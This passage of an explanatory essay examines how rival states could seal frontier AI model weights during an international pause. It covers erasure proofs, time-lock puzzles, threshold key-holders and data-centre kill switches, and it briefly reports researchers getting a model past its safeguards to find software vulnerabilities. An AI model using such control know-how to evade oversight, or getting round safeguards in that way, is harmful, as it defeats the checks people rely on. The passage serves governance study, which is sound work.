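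The hard part is finding a computer that all the rival parties trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend building small clusters that the parties can secure together, and list them among the infrastructure states still need. A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests tamper-evident security cameras that third parties can access. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for verification technology that is not yet ready.

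A ceremony convinces the people who attend it and those who trust them, but anyone, including a government that joins the pause after the sealing, can check a cryptographic proof years later. The parties could use both, with the inspectors watching the encryption and the developer publishing a few hundred proofs about the model's replies.

### Why the ciphertext cannot reveal a copy

The sealed file is the same whether the developer has kept no copies of the weights or fifty, so no test of the file can show how many copies exist. The parties have to look for evidence in the places where copies might be.

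A model in service has copies in many places. Every group of machines that serves customers holds the weights in memory, and usually on disk too. Training leaves *checkpoints*, which are snapshots that let the developer resume after a crash. The last few may be nearly as good as the finished model. Backup systems copy files automatically. Cloud companies, outside evaluators and business partners may hold copies, and a thief may have one that the developer doesn't know about.

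Searching for files with the model's hash would not find every copy, since changing a single weight changes the hash. Developers also make compressed versions of models. Anthropic tested FlashProve on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had reduced to four bits per weight. The same compression would shrink a 2-terabyte model to about 500 gigabytes, and the smaller model might work nearly as well.

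Network records could show whether a copy left a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every wire that connects an AI cluster to the outside world. The taps hash everything that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any of the hashes. A cap on outgoing data would also slow any attempt to copy the weights out. Rinberg reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At a cap of 1 megabyte a second, 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days to leave.

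But the records begin only when somebody installs the taps. If the parties agree to a pause after a model has been in service for six months, they cannot reconstruct where its weights went during those six months. The taps would also miss an employee who carried the weights out on a disk.

People may be the best source of evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which need little new technology. They consider the effectiveness of whistleblowing uncertain because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Secretly running a frontier model for customers or research would involve many people, any of whom might talk, whereas keeping one copy in a safe might involve only one person. An informant can prove that a copy exists, but a search that finds nothing rules out only the places searched.

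### Proving that a machine is empty

Inspectors can get firmer evidence about a particular machine from a *proof of secure erasure*, which doesn't require them to trust the machine's hardware or software. The owner must fill the machine's entire memory with data the inspectors choose, and the inspectors then ask for pieces of it from random locations. If the machine returns them all correctly and fast enough, its memory has almost no room left for anything else.

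Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tests this on AI hardware. Sending 500 terabytes of random data to fill a rack's memory would take two to three hours over a fast link, so the engineers had the machine generate the data itself from a short seed. Each value is the hash of several earlier ones, so a machine that had deleted some values to make room for a hidden file would have to redo a long chain of hashes to recover them.

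The time limit must be too short for a processor to recover a missing value before replying. The engineers allowed one millisecond for each reply, in which their processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. They therefore designed the data so that recovering a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

A hidden 2-terabyte model would take up 0.4 per cent of a 500-terabyte rack. If the machine left out that much of the data to make room for it, about 1,150 random requests would reveal the gap 99 per cent of the time. The inspectors must wipe all the connected machines and disks at once, because the owner could otherwise move the model between them during the wipe.

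Disks are the main obstacle. Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, while wiping a system with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours. The drive it tested slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once its fast cache was full. Even so, losing the machines for a day matters little at the start of a pause that may last years.

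The software that does the wiping needs some memory, which the engineers think they can keep below 1 gibibyte, or about a billion bytes. That is far too little to hold a frontier model but more than enough for the 32-byte content key. An erasure proof can therefore show that a machine no longer holds the weights, but it can't show the same for the key. This is another reason to generate the key on a separate computer that the parties can destroy.

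The proof also doesn't cover a machine the inspectors don't know about, or a disk the owner unplugged the day before. The inspectors would need a reliable inventory of the developer's equipment, and the developer's partners would have to submit to the same procedure.

### Deletion with quantum states

Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this fact to design encryption with *certified deletion*, which lets someone prove that they have destroyed an encrypted message.

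The sender stores each bit in a qubit in one of two ways, which can be pictured as upright and diagonal. Measuring a qubit the wrong way gives a random answer and destroys the bit. The upright bits hide the message and the diagonal ones serve as checks, but the holder doesn't know which qubits are which. To delete the message, the holder measures every qubit diagonally and sends the results to the sender. This destroys the upright bits, and the sender checks that the results for the diagonal qubits match the bits stored in them. Someone who had measured everything upright to keep the message would have to guess the check bits, and would have a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of guessing a hundred correctly. After an honest deletion, the holder cannot read the message even if they later learn the decryption key.

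Dominique Unruh combined quantum states with a time lock in 2014. In *revocable timed-release encryption*, the holder can read the message after a set time, or return it earlier and prove that they have given it up for good. The instructions for measuring the qubits are locked in a puzzle, so the holder cannot read and copy the message before returning it. A developer could use this to leave a deposit with a competitor, in the form of a valuable secret that becomes readable after a year. The competitor would return it unread if the developer had kept its promises.

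Both methods require that the holder has never had the message in ordinary form. A developer has had its model's weights as ordinary data since the start of training, on machines that routinely copy them. It could store the content key in qubits and later prove that it had deleted them, but it might still have an unencrypted copy of the weights. Current technology also cannot preserve the qubits for a pause of several years.

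### Checking that the file is still there

The parties also need to know that the ciphertext survives. The institution storing it might lose part of it through neglect, or destroy it to keep a rival from using the model. Inspectors could check this by recomputing the ciphertext's hash, but they would have to read all 2 terabytes each time.

A Merkle tree makes frequent checks much less work. If the developer divides the ciphertext into about 30 million blocks of 64 kilobytes, the inspectors need to keep only the tree's 32-byte root hash. To check a random block, they ask the institution for it and about 25 other hashes, one from each level of the tree. They then recompute the root, which will match their copy only if the block is unchanged. Checking 460 random blocks takes about 30 megabytes of data and will detect the loss of 1 per cent of the file with 99 per cent probability.

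A smaller loss could still go unnoticed and damage an important part of the model. Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski's *proof of retrievability*, from 2007, deals with this by adding spare data. If the developer makes the stored file about 11 per cent larger, the parties can rebuild the whole ciphertext from any 90 per cent of the blocks. As with proof of replication, fifty random requests will nearly always reveal a loss of more than 10 per cent.

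The model also has to run when the seal opens. The developer should store the software with the weights, because programs written for 2027 chips may not work on those of 2032, and should include some prompts and replies from the sealing to test the opened model against. Rounding differences, which already complicate the ceremony, would be worse on new hardware, so the whole-number version of the model would help here too. Its replies should match exactly on any machine that does the arithmetic correctly, and a single different token would show that something had gone wrong.

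## Would a seal carry out the end terms of a pause?

A lock can carry out the end terms of a pause only if somebody writes them before the weights are sealed, and treaty negotiators have rarely written such terms. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Most set out how a single member may leave a treaty while the problem it addresses remains. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, requires three months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. A few treaties run for a fixed term, which the members can extend.

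### Two proposals for an AI agreement

Finke compares several conditions for loosening the limits on AI. Finke rates a fixed date high on verifiability but low on accuracy, which is how well a condition tracks the real danger. Progress in preparedness, meaning both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, rates high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. Finke also considers national sovereignty and precedent, and thinks signatories would care most about accuracy and rank verifiability third. But anyone building a lock has to put verifiability first, because code can act only on conditions it can check.

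Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting the limits, and these conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre build has taken so far.

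Under this plan, the conditions do not yet exist when a developer seals its model, so it cannot lock the model to them. It can lock the model to a date, or to the approval of whoever will judge the conditions later. It also has to decide what happens if the parties reach no agreement. Finke's wording suggests that the limits would then lapse after five years. A date lock matches this because it opens by default, whereas a lock that needs a vote stays closed until the vote passes.

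Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set no end date. Their draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting the limits:

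- a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems
- a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a cautious development project under global monitoring.

Somebody would have to judge whether each of these end terms had been met. The draft agreement gives an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, the power to amend it. The council must act by consensus and hold a review conference every three years. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips during that time.

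Neither proposal calls for sealing a model. The MIRI draft bans new training runs of more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. It caps further training of existing models at $10^{23}$ FLOP but lets people keep using them. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by 2025. Many models well above the limit for new ones would therefore stay in service.

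Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling new training would not be enough if a developer had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. They say governments would also have to control the system's use, and they expect this to require more invasive measures. Sealing the system would be one such measure.

Finke expects the parties to raise the cap on training in several steps. But a content key gives access to either the whole model or none of it, so the parties could follow a stepwise plan only by sealing several models under separate keys and opening the least capable one first.

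### Joining a date and a vote

If the parties want a lock that cannot open before a certain date and then opens only if a committee agrees, they can divide the content key into two parts, each useless without the other.

For a four-bit key such as 1001, the computer that seals the model picks a random *date part*, say 1100. It compares the date part with the key one bit at a time, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result, 0101, is the *vote part*. The computer locks the date part to a drand round in January 2032 and splits the vote part among seven key-holders, any five of whom can rebuild it.

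Once the date arrives, anyone can read the date part. If five holders also release their shares, making the same comparison between the two parts gives back the key:

$$1100 \oplus 0101 = 1001.$$

As with a single key share, either part alone reveals nothing about the key. In practice both parts would be 256 bits long.

To open this lock early, conspirators need to corrupt both drand and five of the key-holders. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, as in the earlier example, the chance that five or more are dishonest is about 0.018 per cent. If conspirators also have a 1 per cent chance of corrupting drand, and the two risks are independent, the chance that they can open the lock early is about two in a million.

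But the lock won't open if either part is missing. Suppose each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being absent in 2032, and the network has a 10 per cent chance of closing before then without publishing its secret. The model would then have about a 12 per cent chance of staying sealed, mostly because of the network. With the vote alone, the chance would be 2.6 per cent.

The parties can add an emergency route by also splitting the whole content key among the same seven people, so that any six can rebuild it at any time. Opening the model would then take six holders before 2032 and five afterwards. The emergency route would also work if drand closed. However, it weakens the lock, because six dishonest holders could open the model early without corrupting drand.

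### If the date arrives and the risk remains

Suppose a developer seals a model in January 2027 for the five years that Finke recommends. The lock could be a puzzle, a date network such as drand, a vote by five of seven key-holders, or a combination that requires both the date and the vote.

The parties might decide shortly before January 2032 that they need more time. According to Finke, the United States and Russia renewed New START, a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, for five years not long before it was due to expire. With a vote, extending the pause requires no action, because the holders keep their shares. The joined lock also requires no action for an extension after its date.

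As explained earlier, nobody can lengthen a puzzle that others have copied, and drand's members cannot hold back the signature for one file alone.

The parties could extend either lock by encrypting the ciphertext again, locking the new key until 2034, and destroying every copy of the original ciphertext. This works only if they have kept the original in guarded storage since they sealed the weights.

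If the developer published the ciphertext, the seal amounts to a delayed open release. With a date network, everyone who kept the file can read the weights in January 2032, including criminals and states that never joined the pause. With a puzzle, the owner of the fastest chip reads them first and the others follow.

The end of a pause would normally let a developer run and sell its model again, but it would not entitle everyone else to a copy. A public lock lets anyone get a copy once it opens, which the end terms may never have called for and nobody can reverse. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using any model whose weights are already public, and propose only to limit how much further training they can do.

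A developer can keep control of the model by adding a second key of its own, as described earlier, or by keeping the ciphertext private. Only the developer can then read the model when the date arrives. But if the risk remains, the other parties again have only the developer's promise not to run the model.

Finke also warns that developers who expect a pause to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. If the ciphertext were public, every owner of a large cluster could prepare to use the weights on the day they unlocked.

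### If researchers establish safety early

Suppose researchers convince the parties in January 2029 that they can resume safely. Five key-holders could open the model within days.

A puzzle would stay closed, even to the developer that made it, until someone had finished the remaining three years of squarings.

With a date lock, a threshold of drand's members could sign the 2032 round three years early. But conspirators would do the same thing, and publishing the signature would open every other message locked to that round. If members agreed to do it once, even for a good cause, other users would have little reason to trust the network again. The joined lock would also stay closed until 2032 unless the parties had included the emergency route.

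The developer may not lose much by waiting. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model in 2029 would take one-ninth of the computation the original took in 2027. A developer with permission to train again might prefer to build a new model.

However, a pause that restricted research into better training methods, as the MIRI draft would, should slow this decline. The sealed model would keep more of its value, so its owner would lose more if the lock could not open early.

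### If a party withdraws

A state that gave notice in January 2029 under Finke's terms could leave in May, but a puzzle or date lock would still keep its developers out of their own sealed model until 2032. The seal would bind the state for longer than the agreement would. Some states might therefore refuse to seal anything, and Finke thinks signatories would value their freedom to leave more than verifiability.

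The departing state would still have its training data, code and engineers. Under Finke's terms it would also keep its chips, so it could begin training a replacement at once. The MIRI draft would take away its chips first. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, suggests stronger measures for countries worried about others leaving. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres, or require new chips to have approval from several parties to keep running. These measures would make it harder to train a replacement, which no seal can do.

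The remaining states might want their own models back to avoid falling behind. With a vote, they could open them even if the departing state controlled one of the seven shares, because the other six holders could still reach the threshold of five. Three departures would block the opening. With the joined lock, the remaining states would have to wait until 2032 or use the emergency route, which all six remaining holders would have to approve.

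The holders should not release a key as soon as a state gives notice, because the state may change its mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and left for good in 2003. If the other members had responded to the 1993 notice by unsealing something dangerous, they could not have sealed it again after the reversal. The holders could agree to open on withdrawal but release their shares only on the last day of the notice period.

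### If an outsider catches up

Finke included a withdrawal clause mainly because a state outside the agreement might develop frontier AI. Suppose such a state trains a model in 2029 that is as capable as the sealed one. A puzzle or date lock would then keep the signatories from using capabilities their rival already had. A vote could open the seal, but this would only bring them level with the rival and would not recover the time they had spent without the model.

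No lock could have prevented this, because a seal protects one set of weights and the outsider trained another. Matching a sealed model also gets easier as the computation required falls. Suppose the sealed model took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. If the computation needed continued to fall by a factor of three each year, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP could produce an equal model after a little over four years. That run would be just within the MIRI draft's limit for new training, so a signatory could comply with the limit and still match the sealed model before the five years were up.

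The drafters foresaw this problem, so they restrict research and let a technical body lower the limit. They also require inspectors' approval for any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP. But these controls apply to laboratories and chips, and they would be just as necessary if no weights were sealed.

The table shows what each lock would do by 2032 in the four cases, assuming that the puzzle takes exactly five years and that the ciphertexts for the puzzle and the date network are public.

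| What happens | Public puzzle | Date network | Vote by five of seven | Date and vote joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date arrives and the risk remains | Opens to anyone who has done the squarings | Opens to everyone with the file | Stays closed until five agree | Stays closed until five agree |
| Researchers establish safety in 2029 | Stays closed until 2032 | Stays closed until 2032 | Opens if five agree | Stays closed until 2032, unless six use the emergency route |
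| A party withdraws in 2029 | Stays closed until 2032 | Stays closed until 2032 | Opens if five agree | Stays closed until 2032, unless six use the emergency route |
| An outsider catches up in 2029 | Stays closed until 2032 | Stays closed until 2032 | Opens if five agree | Stays closed until 2032, unless six use the emergency route |

Only the vote can respond to all four cases, because people make the decision each time. The puzzle and the date network work the same way whether the pause succeeds or collapses. The joined lock seems to fit Finke's plan best, since it guarantees the first five years and leaves any extension to people who will know more by then. It would not be automatic, though, because the holders could still ignore any conditions the new organisation had proposed.

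### What a lone developer's lock is worth

The outsider could be anyone who publishes an *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download), not only a foreign state. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

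Suppose one developer sealed the world's best model in January 2027 while everyone else kept developing theirs. If open-weight models lagged the best by four months, anyone could download an equally capable model by about May. For the remaining 56 months of the 60-month lock, the sealed model would be no better than what was available for free. Competitors with closed models might catch up even sooner.

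Other estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. In December 2026 he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones. Even if the lag were nine months, a five-year lock would outlast the developer's lead by more than four years.

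An average lag can also understate the lag for the ability that made the developer want to seal the model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for skills used in cyberattacks. A developer that feared such attacks might gain an extra two or three months. It might gain more if it had never released the model, because these estimates compare published models and nobody outside the company could have learned from the sealed model's outputs.

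Scher and colleagues reach a similar figure for a whole country, estimating that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They expect the next competitor to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused but did nothing to restrain others.

Even if every company sealed its closed models on the same day, developers could still start from the best open-weight model. By Epoch AI's estimate, this would move the starting point for new work back by only about four months. To move it back further, governments would have to stop people from using open-weight files that are already on computers around the world.

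### A promise that is harder to break

A few months can still matter if a developer needs time to warn others or fix a security flaw. A seal is also much more useful when the main competitors have agreed to stop training, because rivals then take longer to overtake the sealed model. It can then solve a problem that limits on training leave open.

A company that has stopped selling a model can still use it in private, for instance to help design a successor. Competitors would have to trust the company or monitor what its chips were doing. Scher and colleagues think checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. If the agreement required the company to seal the model, inspectors would no longer have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, because any sign of the model running would be evidence of a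 violation.

The seal would also make the promise less dependent on who runs the company. A chief executive who took over in 2029 could not quietly start using a date-locked model again. If two rivals sealed comparable models at the same time, each would give up the same advantage and have less reason to fear that the other was secretly using its model. This assurance is only as good as the evidence that neither had kept a readable copy.

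Sealing also makes theft less rewarding. A thief who copies the plain weights can use them that day, but one who copies a date-locked ciphertext has to wait until the lock opens. The model may be badly out of date by then if the rest of the world has kept training, but if the pause has worked, it may still be near the frontier in 2032. The parties to a successful pause therefore have the most reason to make unlocking require a vote as well as the date, so that a thief cannot get the model just by waiting.

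## Who could open, block or change the lock?

A lock that needs a vote gives power to the voters, but others have power over it too. Its builders may know a way around it, people who can amend its rules may be able to weaken it, and governments can give orders to both groups.

### Making a puzzle whose primes nobody knows

A developer that makes its own squaring puzzle knows the primes and the content key, and can open the seal with either. Its rivals have to trust its claim that it erased both.

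The parties can instead generate the modulus together, so that nobody ever sees the primes. Suppose two parties end up with the earlier modulus, $n = 253$. The first secretly picked 3 and 7, and the second picked 8 and 16. The primes are the sums, $3 + 8 = 11$ and $7 + 16 = 23$, but neither party knows either sum. The modulus is

$$(3+8)(7+16) = 3 \times 7 + 8 \times 16 + 3 \times 16 + 8 \times 7 = 253.$$

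Each party can compute one of the first two products alone, but the last two combine secrets from both. To multiply 3 by 16, the parties can use *oblivious transfer*, in which a sender offers two numbers and a receiver takes one. The sender doesn't learn which number the receiver took, and the receiver doesn't learn the other number.

The second party writes 16 in binary. For each digit, the first party offers two numbers, a random number and that same number plus 3 times the digit's place value. The second party takes the random number if the digit is 0 and the larger one if it is 1. Its total is then 48 more than the total of the first party's random numbers. The parties combine these totals with the rest of the sum before revealing anything, so they reveal only 253.

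They also have to check that both hidden sums are prime. Two random odd numbers of 1,024 bits are both prime only about once in 126,000 tries, so the parties discard candidates with small factors first. Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a test in 1997 that works on the rest without revealing the primes. It applies when both primes leave remainder 3 after division by 4, as 11 and 23 do. The parties pick a suitable random number, say 7, and check that raising it to a quarter of $\varphi(n)$, here 55, gives 1 or −1 modulo $n$. Each calculates one part from its own secrets:

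$$7^{(254-3-7)/4} = 7^{61} \equiv 249, \qquad 7^{(8+16)/4} = 7^{6} \equiv 4 \pmod{253}.$$

The exponents differ by 55, so the results must match or add up to 253, as they do here. A modulus with the wrong kind of factors will almost always fail after a few dozen such tests.

Boneh and Franklin's method was safe only if everyone followed the procedure and most participants did not pool their secrets. *Multiparty Generation of an RSA Modulus* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that is secure against any group of conspirators, even if they break the rules. *Scaling Distributed RSA Modulus Generation with a Dishonest Majority* (Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) presents a version for thousands of parties. A cheat can still stop the procedure, but the others then learn who did it. *Diogenes* (Chen, Hazay and colleagues) lists the 1996 time-lock puzzle among the uses of such a modulus.

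Attias, Vigneri and Dimitrov point out in *On the Decentralized Generation of the RSA Moduli in Multi-Party Settings* (2019) that a verifiable delay function needs only the public modulus. A seal needs one more step, because the maker of a puzzle also has to know the result of the squarings. The parties could use a method that Giulio Malavolta and Sri Aravinda Krishnan Thyagarajan published in 2019. In a further joint computation, they work out that squaring 2 ten times gives 71, publish the 71 and erase their secrets. Anyone can then make a puzzle by choosing a number, say 3. The starting value is $2^3 = 8$, and the value that hides the key is $71^3 \equiv 169$. A solver who squares 8 ten times also reaches 169.

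The maker can open the puzzle without the primes because it knows the 3, so the parties would have to choose that number jointly as well.

### What one honest participant guarantees

The short proofs for a Bitcoin-clock lock often need a joint set-up too, commonly a "powers-of-tau" ceremony. In *Lite-PoT* (2025), participants take turns altering a set of public numbers, each using their own secret. Suppose three participants have the secrets 3, 5 and 4, which multiply to 9 modulo 17. If the first two conspire, they know that their secrets multiply to 15, but the full product could still be anything from 1 to 16. The result is safe if just one participant destroys their secret. *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation* (2026) relies on the same guarantee, which fails only if every contribution leaks or comes from a conspirator.

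A state that takes part and destroys its own secret therefore doesn't have to trust that anyone else did the same. *Proof of All* (2019) observes that this doesn't help people who join later, because they have to trust that somebody in the original group was honest. A state that joined the pause in its third year would be in that position, and so would a new government that distrusted the officials its predecessor had sent.

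One honest participant is enough to keep the secret safe, but not to make the ceremony fair. *Lite-PoT* also requires that everyone agree on the final numbers and be able to inspect the earlier versions. Nobody may replace the numbers with a set whose secret they know, or shut a participant out. A coordinator who admitted only allies could meet every requirement except the one against shutting people out, and still learn the secret. Like key-holders, participants should run independently written software.

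The parties could avoid secrets altogether by squaring in a class group, or by using a random modulus so large that probably nobody can factor it. *Proof of All* describes the second option and notes that users of such groups must assume nobody can generate the public parameters in a way that reveals the group's size. With either option, as with a VDF, somebody has to do all the squarings before anyone can lock a key with the result. This is less of a problem for a one-month lock, because the parties could spend a month squaring in public and then use the published result to make as many one-month puzzles as they liked.

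### Changing the rules can open the lock

Key-holders can change their membership and threshold during the pause by handing their shares to a new group. This lets them replace a member who has died, but it also creates another way to open the model.

Suppose five of seven holders must agree to open the model, but any four may vote to replace a member. A handover to new members needs shares from five current holders. But if the holders' machines automatically carry out any change that four have approved, a fifth machine will supply its share without its owner's consent. Four allies could then replace the other three holders with people they control and open the model, which makes the real threshold four. The flaw found in drand's software in 2025 was more extreme, since one operator could approve changes on behalf of everyone.

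Changing the rules should therefore take at least as many votes as opening the model. However, if it takes more, such as six, the group cannot replace anyone after losing two holders. The remaining five can still open the model, but not if they lose another member.

Somebody also has to decide what the conditions mean. Finke suggests that the signatories could appoint a council of experts and relax the limits when it approves, but warns that states and experts may disagree about how to weigh mass unemployment against an AI system that escapes control, and that the council may be more or less cautious than the states that appointed it. The council would have a great deal of discretion if it had to predict the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, and less if it only had to judge whether researchers had solved a list of stated problems. Companies with money at stake would also try to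 satisfy the wording of the conditions, regardless of what the conditions were meant to achieve.

If the council's signature unlocks the content key directly, the states cannot overrule a bad decision. If the council only advises the key-holders, they can reject any of its decisions, good or bad. Under either arrangement, states could still disagree about who remains a party. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. In a similar dispute over a pause, some parties would count the departing state's vote and others would not, but its key share would work whether or not its vote counted.

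### Emergency keys and the argument over escrow

The parties may want an emergency key in case the ordinary rules fail. Researchers might need it, for example, to study a sealed model after a similar one has caused harm. Cryptographers and governments have argued about such keys since the 1990s. In *key escrow*, a third party stores a copy of a key so that the authorities can read encrypted messages when the law allows.

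In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. But the agencies were in the Commerce Department and the Treasury, so a single government controlled both halves. In 1996 Rivest and colleagues suggested limiting escrow with a time lock, so that the government could get the keys only after a fixed period, such as a year.

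The following year, Rivest and ten other specialists argued against escrow in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They said that a store of keys would attract thieves, that insiders could abuse their access, and that a system complex enough to serve everyone would be expensive and hard to secure. Many of them returned to the subject in 2015 in *Keys Under Doormats*, and asked which governments should have access to products used worldwide.

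The objections about cost and complexity are weaker for a sealed model, which has a single key that perhaps nobody will need before the release date. Escrow would have covered millions of keys, with officials expecting access within hours. The objection about thieves is stronger, because a frontier model is worth far more than most people's messages. The question about governments is just as hard to answer.

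Escrow systems also let officials read messages without the owner's knowledge, whereas the parties to a pause would want everyone to know when somebody used the emergency key. Splitting the key cannot guarantee this, since the holders can combine their shares in private. A chip could record each use before releasing the key, but the parties would then have to trust the chip.

### When a government gives an order

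On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the security concern in detail. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

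The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Both sides had access to the evidence but disagreed about whether it justified the order, and the government's view prevailed.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to a letter quoted in Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releasing future models. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked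 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

Techzine concluded that one government could take the world's most advanced model out of use, but expected the effect to be temporary because other developers would catch up. Anthropic kept the weights throughout, so it could restore access the day after the controls ended.

Under a similar order, sending a key share to a colleague abroad might count as exporting the model, so American key-holders might have to stay out of a vote. A government could also demand their shares, and some countries can forbid anyone who receives such a demand to disclose it. But no order can make a puzzle open sooner or produce a share that exists only in another country.

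A court could also order a chip maker to write software that weakens the protection on a content key held in its chip. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would accept only software that Apple had signed, so the FBI could not use its own. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after someone else found a way into the phone. A chip designer could guard against such an order by making the chip erase its key before it accepts new software, but then nobody could fix a flaw without losing the key.

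### Two governments and seven shares

In an agreement between only two governments, at least one will be able to open the seal or block its opening alone, however the shares are divided and whatever the threshold. Suppose American and Chinese institutions hold all seven shares. If the American institutions hold too few to reach the threshold, they need at least one Chinese share, so China can block the opening by refusing to provide any. Likewise, the United States can block the opening if the Chinese institutions hold too few.

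Placing holders in other countries can change this. With a threshold of five, any government with authority over three of the seven holders can block the opening. No government should therefore have authority over more than two, which means spreading the holders across at least four countries. With a threshold of four, the parties could give three shares to each of the two powers and one to a neutral country. Neither power could then open the seal or block its opening alone. But either could open it with the neutral country's help, which would make that country a target for pressure from both.

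Finke describes a more ambitious scenario in which signatories jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke considers this more favourable than an ordinary treaty but assumes it will not be available.

A content key stops mattering once somebody has used it to copy the weights. With these keys, a data centre would have to keep renewing its permission to run, so the other signatories would keep their power even after a seal had opened. But a state could also use its key to shut down a rival's data centres in an unrelated dispute. Any country that feared this would have a reason to build chips without the lock. Scher and Thiergart stress that controls built into chips require a secure supply chain, in which every new chip has the right mechanism and enough protection against tampering.

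### Who can refuse at the end?

Even when the agreement allows the model to be opened, the people who store the ciphertext can prevent it by destroying the file or refusing to hand it over. They don't need any part of the key to do this. A developer with its own second key can refuse to use it, and a chip manufacturer can revoke the certificates that the opening depends on.

A key-holder who secretly wants to block the opening can pretend to have lost its share. The other holders may be unable to tell this from a real loss, such as the one by an IACR trustee. If the holders sign weekly test messages, a share that disappears on the day of the vote will at least look suspicious.

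*Time-lock encryption* mentions chaining several groups together, so that each decrypts something the next one needs, and points out that every group then has a veto. The last group also gets the content key before anyone else, so it could read the model and then claim that its own step had failed.

### Should the parties trust anyone?

*Time-lock encryption* treats any trusted third party as a weakness. Key-holders may grow impatient and pool their secrets, and Intel's SGX, a widely used type of secure hardware, has a history of security problems. Even a spacecraft so distant that its signals took the required time to arrive would be a third party, because someone might have stolen its private key. *Time-lock encryption* therefore favors locks that are opened by computation, although it is hard to predict how long the computation will take.

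Rivest and colleagues, by contrast, preferred agents where exact timing matters. Their agents' task is so simple that a small tamper-proof device could do it, which would leave fewer people to bribe.

The essay and the paper by Rivest and colleagues address different uses. The essay starts from the WikiLeaks case, where a supporter who betrayed the leaker might never be punished. Rivest and colleagues considered auctions, where every bid must open at a known time and the auctioneer can usually take a dishonest agent to court. The early solution of LCS35 supports Rivest and colleagues on timing, while the closure of drand's fastnet supports the essay's doubts about depending on an institution.

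A pause has elements of both cases, since the parties distrust each other but can negotiate who holds the shares. With a puzzle, they would still have to trust the set-up and guess the speed of the fastest chip any rival might secretly own. They can choose key-holders from several countries and replace those who become unreliable, but they can't do much about a secret chip. A carefully chosen group of key-holders therefore seems safer for a seal that has to last for years, provided the parties can find enough holders outside any one government's control.

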